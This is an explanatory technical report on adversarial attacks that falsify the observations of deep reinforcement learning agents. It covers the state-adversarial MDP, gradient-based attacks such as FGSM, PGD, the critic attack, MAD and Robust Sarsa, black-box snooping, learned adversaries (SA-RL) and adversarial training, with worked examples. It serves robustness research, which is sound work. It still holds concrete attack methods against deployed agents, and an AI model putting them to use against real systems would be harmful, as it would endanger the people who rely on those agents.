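# Learned adversaries against the observations of reinforcement learning agents, and training agents to withstand them

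## What does an attack on an agent's observations change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called an observation, then acts and receives a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observation into an action. Such networks have learned to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. Like image classifiers, they can produce a very different output after a small, well-chosen change to the input. An observation attack exploits this weakness by changing only what the agent observes, so any harm comes from the actions the agent then takes.

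Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents in 2017, mostly by altering the pixels of Atari games. Observations can also be wrong without an attack, because real sensors drift and misread. An agent that copes with the worst error of a given size also copes with every accidental error of that size.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, a full description of the situation. For a walking robot, this is roughly the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent picks an action a, such as a set of torques for its motors. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward R(s, a, s′). Training adjusts the agent's policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

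What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts in s and follows its policy. A close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the recursion that makes both functions learnable: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. (The scores that papers report for the robot tasks below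 are plain sums of reward over an episode, one run from start to finish, with no discount.)

Two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), come up often in this field. PPO is a policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy for a while, makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. SAC is off-policy, meaning it learns repeatedly from stored experience, including experience from older versions of the policy.

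### The adversary's place in the loop

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal model of the attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and R, p and γ are the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, as before. The new part, B, gives each state s a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations that the adversary may substitute for s.

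At each step, the environment is in the true state s. The adversary sees s and picks a perturbed observation ŝ from B(s). The victim, which is the trained agent under attack, sees only ŝ and draws its action a from π(a | ŝ). The environment then moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the reward also depends on s rather than ŝ.

Suppose, for example, that a car navigates by satellite and its position fix reads two metres too far to the left. The false reading doesn't change the position of the car or of the wall on its right, but a policy that trusts the fix steers right to correct an error that doesn't exist, and that steering can drive the car into the wall.

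B(s) limits which observations the adversary can substitute for s. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because the adversary could remove all information from the victim's input. Usually B(s) is a small neighbourhood of s, such as the error range specified by a sensor's manufacturer, so that the observation stays meaningful though inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which false observations reduce an optimal policy's value to 0. In state 1 the second action earns a reward of 1 and the first earns 0; in states 2 and 3 the rewards are reversed. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always chooses correctly has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in every state. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The agent then picks the wrong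 action every time, and its value drops to 0 in every state, although neither its policy nor the environment's rules have changed. A policy that picks between the two actions at random does worse than the optimal policy when there is no adversary, but its value stays at 50 under attack because it ignores its observations.

The example also shows that an attack can leave an agent with no single best policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Here, a policy that always takes the first action has a value of 100 in states 2 and 3 even under attack, but 0 in state 1, while the coin-tossing policy has a value of 50 in all three. No policy that depends only on the current observation can match the better of these two values in every state. To get 100 in states 2 and 3, it must take the first action there whatever the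 adversary displays, including state 1. It therefore also takes the first action when it really is in state 1, and earns nothing. A designer has to accept a lower value from some starting states to get a higher value from others.

### The budget and the four robot tasks

In most experiments B(s) is a box around the true state. The adversary may change every coordinate of the observation at once, but none by more than the budget ε:

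B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i}

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ limit. It applies afresh at each step, and the adversary does not use up any allowance by attacking often.

Most of the evidence comes from four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. All four earn reward mainly by moving forward. The observation sizes and budgets below come from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives the natural reward, which is the average episode return with no attack, for the paper's ordinary PPO agents. These scores are dated and are included only to show the scale of each task.

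| Task | Body | Numbers in the observation | Usual budget ε | Natural reward, PPO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, running | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 |

In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues apply the budgets to normalised observations rather than to raw values in metres or radians, so that quantities as different as a height and a joint speed are on a comparable scale. For the agents they trained with an algorithm called DDPG, they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, measured while an ordinary agent ran without attack. On that reading, a budget of 0.15 lets the adversary misreport each number by up to 15 per cent of its standard deviation. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the adversary can shift the reading by up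 to 3 degrees either way. For their PPO agents, they report normalised states without giving the factor, so the same conversion is plausible but not confirmed.

A three-degree change to a single reading is probably harmless, but the adversary shifts all the readings together at each step, in whichever combination does the most harm. The total change it can make also grows with the number of readings. Measured as a straight-line distance in normalised units, the largest change is about 0.25 in Hopper and about 1.6 in Ant, which has ten times as many readings and twice the budget for each. Budgets for the same task can vary between experiments, so scores under attack are comparable only where the budgets match. The 2020 experiments with DDPG, for example, gave the adversary a budget of 0.2 on Ant.

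### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Two other lines of research also train an agent alongside an adversary, and readers easily confuse them with this one. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary acts directly on the environment, and the goal is an agent that tolerates changes in mass, friction or length. In the 2019 work on adversarial policies by Adam Gleave and colleagues, the adversary is another player in a shared world. Its movements can confuse the victim, but they do so by changing the world the victim observes. An observation adversary changes only the observations, so it can affect the world only through the victim's actions.

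Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that these attacks also differ mathematically. When a fixed adversary disturbs the environment or acts in it, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the adversary's behaviour as part of the dynamics. If the fixed adversary instead falsifies observations, the agent can no longer be sure which state it is in. It then faces a partially observable problem, which is much harder to solve and in which memory of earlier observations can help. A standard partially observable model still doesn't capture the full threat, because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, whereas the adversary in the SA-MDP may choose its perturbations to suit the policy under attack.

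Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's network, including its weights, and can compute how each input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only run the victim and watch what happens, but with enough episodes it can still learn which perturbations hurt the victim. The worst adversary for a given victim can be learned this way, as a second policy.

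Attacks also differ in timing. A test-time attack targets an agent whose policy is fixed after training, while poisoning corrupts the training itself. Wu and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that alter rewards or the rules that determine the next state, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. This report concerns test-time attacks. When developers add an adversary to training, they do so deliberately, as a defence.

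### Two sources of weakness

Why does a small false reading do so much harm? In their 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues separate two causes.

One weakness lies in the network. An agent that plays the video game Pong from screen pixels has to work out where the ball is and how fast it is moving. Networks do this well on ordinary frames, but their output can swing sharply when many pixels change by a barely visible amount. In 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an unprotected agent scored 21 at Pong, the best possible result. When an attack shifted each pixel the agent saw by at most 1/255 of its range, without changing the game itself, the agent scored −21, the worst possible.

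The other cause lies in the policy, and would remain even if perception were perfect. To isolate it, Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. Instead of a neural network, the agent used a table of the best action for each square, computed exactly, and without interference it walked to the target. When an adversary reported one of the four neighbouring squares in place of the true one, the agent took the best action for the reported square and repeatedly walked into a trap. It failed because its route left no room for an error of one square, not because it misread an image or reacted sharply to a tiny change.

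The attacked observations still contained enough information to do better. A planning program given the same grid and adversary found a policy with only eight internal memory states that earned nearly the full reward. So the table failed because it used each observation alone and treated it as correct.

A robot whose policy is a neural network has both weaknesses, and a fall alone is not enough to tell which one caused it. A smoothness regulariser, which penalises how much the policy's output can change within the budget during training, addresses the first. It does not directly teach the agent to keep its distance from the traps. To learn that, the agent needs some experience of being misled.

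## How do gradient-based attacks choose a perturbation?

At every step, the budget limits the adversary to a box of permitted observations around the true state. The box is too large to search in full, since for Ant, with 111 readings, it has 2¹¹¹ corners. Gradient-based attacks instead use the victim's own network to find a harmful direction. The gradient of a function lists its slope along each input coordinate, which is how fast the function rises as that coordinate increases. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so an attacker who has the victim's weights can get them with little computation. The attacks below differ mainly in which function they try to raise or lower.

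### Away from the preferred action

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method from image classification to agents that play Atari games. The method is easiest to follow for a linear victim. Suppose the victim chooses between two actions by scoring each with a weighted sum of three readings, and the first action's weights minus the second's are (2, −1, 0.5). If the adversary has a budget of 0.1, meaning it can change each reading by at most 0.1, it can reduce the first action's lead most by lowering the first reading, raising the second and lowering the third, each by 0.1. These changes reduce the lead by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, for a total of 0.35, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute differences in weights, 0.1 × 3.5. If the lead was 0.3, the second action now scores 0.05 higher than the first, and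 the victim chooses it.

The same sum explains why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. The Atari networks that Huang and colleagues attacked read four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If each weight had a size of 0.01, a budget of 0.001 would shift the lead by 0.28. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the lead by less than 0.002.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough region it is nearly so, and the gradient then plays the part of the weights. The attack becomes

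ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ(s)), where J(s) = −log π(a\*|s)

Here a\* is the action that the victim prefers at the true state, and the attack holds it fixed while computing the gradient. J rises as the probability of a\* falls, so the attack moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction makes a\* less likely. The attacker needs only the policy's weights, but must assume that the victim is well trained, since pushing a poorly trained victim away from its preferred action may help it.

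Gradient-based attacks need an extra step when the victim is a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A very small change to the input almost never affects which action that is, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore use a softmax to turn the estimates into probabilities that vary smoothly, and differentiate those. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still takes the action with the highest estimate.

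They also tried limits other than the ℓ∞ box. If the limit is on the total change across the image, the attacker does best by changing a few influential pixels a lot. In one frame of Pong, the resulting perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

A single step trusts the slopes measured at s, which may no longer hold at the edge of the box. The usual remedy is to take several smaller steps and measure the slopes again after each. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) gives the update as

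ŝ⁰ = s,  ŝᵏ⁺¹ = clip(ŝᵏ + α · sign(∇J(ŝᵏ)))

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any coordinate that has strayed outside the budget back to its limit. This is projected gradient descent. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked Atari agents with ten such steps per frame and gave their most robust agents a further test with fifty. Extra steps search the box more thoroughly, but the goal is still only to make a\* less likely.

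### Towards the worst action

That goal doesn't suit reinforcement learning well. Wrong labels in image classification all count as equally bad, but some actions are worse than others. Suppose a victim can choose between three actions whose expected returns are 10, 9 and 1. An attack that only suppresses the victim's preferred action may lead it to take the second, which lowers its expected return by 1, when the third would have lowered it by 9.

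Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aim for the third action directly. They define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q value, and count a perturbation as an attack if it makes that action more likely. With discrete actions, the attacker minimises −log π(a_w|ŝ), where a_w is the worst action. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, it looks for

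ŝ = the observation in B(s) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ))

In this formula, Q takes the true state and the policy takes the perturbed observation, so the result is the return the victim can expect if it takes the action in the true state that it would choose from the perturbed observation. Researchers call this the critic attack because actor-critic algorithms such as DDPG train a network for Q (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor).

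The original version, by Pattanaik and colleagues, used the full gradient of Q(s, π(s)) with respect to s, which has two parts. The first is the change in value if the robot were actually in a slightly different state. The second is the change if the robot stayed where it was but acted on a slightly different reading. An observation attack can change only the robot's action, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the first part and found the corrected attack more successful.

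As a safeguard, the original attack tried several random step lengths along the direction it found, checked which action the victim would take after each, and kept the candidate whose action had the lowest Q value in the true state. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested a version without a gradient, which applied the same check to samples of random noise. On two small control tasks, cart-pole and mountain car, the gradient version did the most damage, but the random version still did more damage than the sign attack of Huang and colleagues. So a good part of the gain apparently came from checking candidates against a value function.

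Dependence on that value function is also the attack's weak point. Zhang and colleagues list three problems:

- If the critic is poorly trained, or its slopes are uninformative, the attack has no reliable direction to follow.
- The critic is a by-product of training that the victim doesn't use when it runs, so an attacker may not have it. A test of robustness that depends on it partly measures the critic.
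- PPO trains no Q function, only V(s), the value of a state.

Some researchers adapted the attack to PPO by looking for the perturbed observation ŝ that minimises V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the return the victim could expect if ŝ were true, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the victim's action will be harmful in the real state. For example, if a false reading makes a walking robot appear to be about to fall, V(ŝ) is very low, but the robot may respond by planting its feet, which does little harm if it is upright. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's poor performance against PPO agents to this mismatch.

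### As far as possible from the original action

An attacker can do without a value function by looking only at how much the victim's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack (MAD) picks the ŝ in B(s) that maximises the KL divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The PPO agents in the robot tasks choose each torque from a bell curve. The network sets the mean μ, and the spread is the same in every state. The attack then maximises

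(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

where Σ holds the variances. In effect, it adds up the squared changes in the motors' mean torques after dividing each change by that motor's usual spread. A shift of 0.2 counts as 4 for a motor whose torque normally varies by 0.1, and as only 0.25 for one that varies by 0.4.

The search can't start from s, because the difference is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so the gradient there is zero too. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to every gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

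MAD needs only the policy's weights, but it doesn't measure harm. It treats one extra unit of knee torque the same as one unit less, even if the first trips the robot and the second makes no difference. The attack is based on a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved: if no permitted perturbation changes the victim's action probabilities much, no attack can reduce its total reward much. The converse doesn't hold, because a large change of action may be harmless.

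### A value function made for the attack

Robust Sarsa, also from the 2020 paper, brings harm back in without relying on the training critic. The victim's policy is fixed at test time, so an attacker can run it for a while and learn its Q function afresh. Each recorded sample holds a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action (s, a, r, s′, a′), and the initials give the Sarsa algorithm its name. The attacker trains a network to minimise

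Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum measures how far Q departs from its usual recursion. The second sum is a smoothness penalty, whose maximum is taken over all actions â close to a, for instance within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, the learned Q can drop sharply for an action that barely differs from a. Such a drop is usually an error of the network rather than a real danger, but an attack that follows the gradient would move towards it. The neighbourhood around a has zero width at the start of training and widens gradually.

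After learning Q, the attacker uses gradient descent on ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), as in the critic attack. Zhang and colleagues train several value functions with different penalty weights λ and keep the one that produces the most damaging attack, so the attack is partly tuned to each victim. The attacker still needs the policy's weights to compute the gradient, and enough runs of the victim to learn Q.

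*Towards Robust Policy* (2024) still uses these designs to attack agents trained purely on recorded data. It includes a critic attack, a "robust critic" variant for cases where the original Q function is unreliable, and an "actor attack" that maximises the KL divergence, as MAD does.

### Attacking through an imitation

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute gradients on a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues trained a separate policy on the same game and added the perturbations that fooled it to the victim's observations. These usually worked on the victim too, though less well when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. However, the attacker needs access to the game to train the substitute.

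*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker that lacks that access too. In its example, a vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the agent runs, and receives commands on another channel. The attacker can alter the feed and read some of the other traffic. If it can read the commands, it trains an imitator, a network that predicts the agent's action from each frame, using the intercepted actions as labels. It then runs the fast gradient method on the imitator and puts the perturbed frame into the feed.

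Attackers who can observe less can train other substitute networks. If they see frames and rewards but not actions, they can train a network to predict the victim's return from a frame. If they see only frames, they can train one to predict the next frame. Inkawhich and colleagues report that perturbations computed on such networks significantly reduced the scores of DQN and PPO agents on Atari games. They suggest that a network trained on a related task relies on image features similar to those the victim uses, so a perturbation that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other.

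Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, gave three of these attacks shorter names, which the table below includes.

| Attack | Later name | What it looks for in B(s) | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent | MinBest | lowest probability of the preferred action | policy weights |
| Critic | MinQ | action with the lowest Q in the true state | policy weights and the training critic |
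| Maximal action difference (MAD) | MaxDiff | largest change in the action distribution | policy weights |
| Robust Sarsa | RS | action with the lowest newly learned Q | policy weights and recorded runs with rewards |
| Snooping with an imitator | none | lowest probability of the preferred action, according to the imitator | frames and actions |

### One step at a time

Sun and colleagues call these attacks myopic because they choose each step's perturbation without planning for later steps. A task with two decisions illustrates the drawback. At the first decision, the victim can stop and collect a reward of 4, or continue to the second, where it chooses between rewards of 10 and 0. Without an attack, it continues and collects 10. Suppose the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse either decision.

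The sign attack turns the victim away from its preferred action at the first decision, so the victim stops and gets 4. MAD does the same, since stopping is the only other action. A critic attack also makes the victim stop, because stopping has a Q value of 4 and going on has a Q value of 10. The strongest adversary leaves the first observation unchanged, lets the victim go on to the second decision, and reverses that one, so the victim gets 0.

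The critic attack goes wrong here even with a perfect critic, because Q(s, a) assumes that the victim acts on true observations from then on. Going on is worth 10 only if nobody interferes at the second decision, and the attacker intends to interfere there. Similarly, a value function learned without an attacker will rate a narrow ledge as safe if the robot normally walks it without slipping, so an attack guided by that function won't deliberately lead the robot there.

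Sun and colleagues sort the step-by-step attacks into four types and prove that in some tasks these attacks fail to find the strongest adversary. For MinBest, the proof uses a task with the same structure as the one above. Only experiments can show how often this happens and how much it matters in practice.

Some early attacks took the future into account. Inkawhich and colleagues describe one that predicts the next frame for each action the victim could take, estimates the value of each frame, and attacks only when the values differ widely. This helps the attacker decide when to act, but not which state to lead the victim to. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues presented an "enchanting" attack that tried to lure the victim to a chosen state. To plan, it needed a model that predicted the game's frames, and someone had to specify the target state.

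Robust Sarsa is intermediate between the step-by-step attacks and a learned adversary. Like a learned adversary, it uses whole episodes of the victim's behavior to learn which actions lead to low long-term return. But in its training samples, a′ is the action the victim chose on a true observation, so the learned Q estimates returns without future attacks. In the two-decision task, it would learn that continuing is worth 10 and would therefore make the victim stop.

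Repeating the procedure would fix this. The first round produces an attack that reverses both decisions. If the attacker measures values again with that attack running, going on is worth 0, because the attack spoils the second decision, while stopping is still worth 4. In the second round, the attacker therefore lets the victim go on and reverses only the second decision, which is the strongest attack. Robust Sarsa performs only one round, so it ends with a value function but no plan of attack.

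### Early training on gradient attacks

Several groups tried to defend agents by attacking them during training, so that they would get used to false observations. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, reported preliminary results in which agents retrained on fast gradient sign perturbations became more resilient to that same attack. Retraining on random noise also helped, though perhaps less. Pattanaik and colleagues used their own attack to retrain ordinary agents and saw clear gains, but they measured these on robots and carts with altered physics, such as a different mass or length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents coped any better with false observations.

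Zhang and colleagues tested that in 2020 with stronger attacks, and the results were bad. In Hopper, an ordinary PPO agent earned 3167 without attack and 733 under the worst of five attacks. An agent trained with half its steps under attack earned 174 without attack and 42 under the worst one. An agent trained with every step under attack had hardly learned to move, and earned about 6 and 4. DDPG agents gained little or nothing from training under attack. With half the training steps attacked, their reward under the worst attack fell from 606 to 41 in Hopper and rose from 790 to 837 in Walker2d, a difference far smaller than the variation between episodes. At Pong, a DQN agent trained with half its frames under attack still lost every point to ten-step projected gradient descent, and it also played worse without any attack. Later methods that train against stronger adversaries did much better.

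Training on attacked inputs works for image classifiers but failed for reinforcement learning agents. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent gathering its own data, whereas a classifier trains on a fixed set of images with correct labels. They found that attacks during training made the agent's learning unstable. In their 2021 paper, they add that the early attacks, which typically followed a critic's gradients, were too weak to prepare an agent for stronger ones. For Atari, they suspect that most of the weakness lies in the network's perception, where a smoothness regulariser works better than extra examples.

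The two explanations probably account for different failures, because an attack too weak for the agent to learn anything from may not be strong enough to stop it learning to walk. The PPO agents also trained against the version of the critic attack that minimises V(ŝ), which Zhang and colleagues themselves consider mismatched to the problem. That attack could corrupt enough observations to spoil the training while rarely producing the errors that a better attack would exploit. But a mismatched attack can't be the whole explanation, because the DDPG agents trained against an attack that used a proper Q function and fared little better.

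## Why can the worst adversary be learned as a second policy?

Gradient-based attacks can miss the worst case because they choose each perturbation without planning for later ones. Reinforcement learning can optimize a sequence of choices, so an attacker can use it to train a second policy, the adversary. The adversary's actions are the observations it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. This works because a victim with a fixed policy acts as part of the adversary's environment.

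### Merging the victim with its environment

In an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses ŝ but not the victim's action a. The victim's policy is fixed, however, so once the adversary has picked ŝ, the probability of each action is fixed too. Summing over the actions gives the probability that showing ŝ in state s leads to s′:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and discount factor, in which the actions are perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020, and it is Lemma 1 of their 2021 paper, which bases a practical attack on it.

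The reward in the new process is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −[Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)]  if ŝ is in B(s)

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = C  otherwise

The first line only means that the adversary receives −r whenever the victim receives r. The fraction averages the victim's reward over the actions that can lead to the same s′, since their rewards may differ. Suppose that, when shown ŝ, the victim takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The first has a reward of 2 and leads to s′ half the time, while the second has a reward of 7 and always leads to s′. The probability of reaching s′ is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Two thirds of that probability comes from the first action and one third from the second, so the victim's average reward on reaching s′ is about 3.67 and the adversary's is about −3.67.

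C is a large negative constant that stops the adversary from breaking its budget. By the bound in the 2020 proof, C must be below −100 if the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The victim's discounted rewards can total at most 100, so the adversary can't make up for a single forbidden observation later.

The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's at every step, so its value in any state is the negative of the victim's value under that attack. An optimal policy in the new process therefore minimises the victim's value, which makes it the worst adversary for this victim. By the standard theory of Markov decision processes, some policy that uses no randomness or memory is optimal from every state. So a fixed victim has a single adversary that is worst from every starting state. The victim, however, may have no policy that is best from every starting state against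 an adversary that adapts to it, as the earlier example with two actions showed.

The victim's value under this adversary satisfies a recursion of its own:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

This is the usual recursion for the value of a policy, except for the minimum. For a small task, a computer can solve it directly by setting every value to zero, then going through the states, trying every permitted observation in each, and keeping the lowest result. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the program stops when the values barely change.

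### Working backwards from the end

A task with three states and no discounting shows how the calculation differs from a step-by-step attack. At the start, the victim can go forward to a ledge for a reward of 1, or sideways to safe ground for a reward of 0. On the ledge, the right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives −10. On safe ground, every action gives 5. The episode ends after this second action. Without an attack, the victim goes forward and takes the right action, for a total reward of 11.

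Suppose the adversary can flip any of these choices by showing the victim an observation that makes it take the other action. The merged process is then small enough to write out in full.

| True state | Adversary shows | Victim's action | Adversary's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the truth | forward | −1 | ledge |
| Start | a false observation | side | 0 | safe ground |
| Ledge | the truth | right action | −10 | end |
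| Ledge | a false observation | wrong action | +10 | end |
| Safe ground | either | either | −5 | end |

We can find the best attack by working backward from the last decisions. On the ledge, the adversary does best with a false observation, so the ledge is worth 10 to it. Safe ground is worth −5. At the start, showing the truth gives the adversary −1 and leads to the ledge, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. A false observation gives it 0 and leads to safe ground, for a total of 0 − 5 = −5. The adversary should therefore show the truth at the start and a false observation on the ledge, which leaves the victim with 1 − 10 = −9.

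The critic attack uses the values that hold without interference, 11 for going forward and 5 for going to the side, so it forces the victim to the side, and the victim ends up with 5. Under the optimal attack, going forward is worth only −9, so the critic attack leaves the victim with 14 more than the optimal adversary would.

### The SA-RL algorithm

To work backwards, the attacker must know every transition and reward, and list every state. Neither is realistic for a walking robot. Reinforcement learning needs only samples, so an attacker can apply a standard algorithm to the merged process without writing out its states, transitions and rewards. The 2021 paper's version of this attack is known as SA-RL.

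1. Take the victim's fixed policy π and create a new neural network ν for the adversary. Given the true state s, ν produces a probability distribution over perturbations Δ, with one number for each coordinate of the observation.
2. Draw a perturbation Δ from ν(· | s).
3. Add Δ to s and project the result into B(s) to get ŝ. When B(s) is a box, this just means clipping each coordinate. If a reading is 0.40, its perturbation is 0.23 and the budget is 0.15, the victim sees 0.55.
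4. Show ŝ to the victim and draw its action a from π(· | ŝ).
5. Carry out a in the environment, which returns the victim's reward r and the next true state s′.
6. Store (s, Δ, −r, s′), then repeat from step 2 in state s′ until the batch is full.
7. Update ν with PPO, discard the batch and collect a new one with the improved adversary.

After a set number of rounds, ν is the attack. The constant C from Lemma 1 is unnecessary here because clipping keeps forbidden observations from reaching the victim.

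The procedure never differentiates the victim's network. PPO makes perturbations more likely if they did better than expected, which requires only the gradient of log ν(Δ | s) with respect to the adversary's own weights. Step 4 only runs the victim. An attacker can therefore use SA-RL on a victim whose weights are secret, but must observe the true state and the victim's reward at every step and run the victim for many episodes. This is easy in a simulator, but on a deployed machine the practice attacks would probably attract attention long before the adversary became effective.

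Zhang and colleagues show that the method works even in the grid world described earlier, where the victim follows an exact table of best actions. A table has no gradient, so gradient-based attacks can't be used on it, but the merged process still exists. In that process, the adversary earns 1 each time the victim enters a trap and loses 1 if the victim reaches the target, which ends the game. The solution is the attack that repeatedly sent the victim into a trap. The paper gives the victim's reward as −∞. This must be the undiscounted sum over an endless episode, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, even a trap at every step would lower the total by no more than 10.

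### What "optimal" covers

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack because the guarantee of optimality applies to the exact solution of the merged process, which a trained network only approximates.

Even the exact solution is optimal only for one victim and one budget. Retraining the victim changes π and the transition probabilities that the adversary planned with, so the old adversary may do little harm to the new policy. The solution also minimises the average return rather than the return of the single worst episode. Because that return is discounted, late harm counts slightly less than it does in the plain sums that papers report as scores.

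The lemma also assumes that the victim has no memory. If the victim remembers earlier observations, a false reading can change what it does many steps later, and the adversary can no longer predict its response from the true state alone. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the argument still holds for a victim that uses a limited history, provided that the adversary's state includes the same history. This makes the adversary's decision process much larger. For victims with recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a recurrent network too.

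Training brings in errors that have nothing to do with these assumptions. The ledge task shows how an adversary can settle on a weak attack. Suppose a half-trained adversary flips the victim's choice on the ledge with probability q. If it lets the victim go forward, it earns on average

−1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 11

while forcing the victim to the side earns −5. Going forward is therefore the better option only if q is above 0.3. An adversary that starts with q = 0.1 will learn to force the victim to the side. After that it hardly ever sees the ledge, so it has little chance to find out what it could do there, and it ends up with the same result as the critic attack. Random exploration makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

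In practice, the strength of the learned adversary depends a good deal on the training settings. Zhang and colleagues varied the adversary's learning rates, whether these declined during training, and a bonus for keeping its choices random. They trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each victim and reported the most harmful one. Even so, the Robust Sarsa attack forced a lower average return than the best learned adversary on 5 of the 28 victims in their full results. A true optimum would be at least as strong as any other attack with the same budget. Returns varied widely between episodes, so some of these five results may be due to chance, but the learned adversary was clearly not guaranteed to be the strongest available.

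Apart from sampling error, a victim's return under a learned adversary is an upper limit on its worst-case return. If a robot still earns 1,000 under the strongest adversary anyone has trained, its true worst case is 1,000 or lower, and the experiment can't show how much lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the strongest of their adversaries "determines the true robustness of an agent".

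### Earlier versions of the idea

Before Lemma 1 appeared, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, had already trained a network to mislead a victim over many steps. They attacked deep Q-networks that played Pong by placing a second network g in front of the victim's network Q to add a perturbation g(x) to each input x. The combination Q(x + g(x)) is itself a deep Q-network, so they trained it with ordinary Q-learning on a reward of the attacker's choice, updating only the weights of g. The learning signal has to pass back through the victim to reach g, so unlike SA-RL this method needs the victim's gradients during training. After training, g produces each perturbation in a single pass.

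In the experiment, the attacker earned a point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Without an attack, eight victims trained to win at Pong did this around 100 times in 40,000 frames. With g in place, they did it about as often as agents trained from scratch to aim for the middle. The attack had given the victims a new goal, which is harder than making them lose. The perturbations were visible at the budget used, but according to the paper they wouldn't have bothered a human player.

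Tretschk and colleagues compared this with a two-part attack, in which one agent, trained to aim for the middle, picked an action for each frame and the fast gradient sign method pushed the victim towards it. The two attacks did about equally well on the five victims they had trained themselves. On three ready-made victims that had been trained for longer, the two-part attack did clearly worse, because the victim took the chosen action only 49 to 61 per cent of the time. The agent picking the actions had been trained as if the victim would always take them. Training g together with the victim avoids this problem, because a perturbation that fails to change the victim's action gets no reward.

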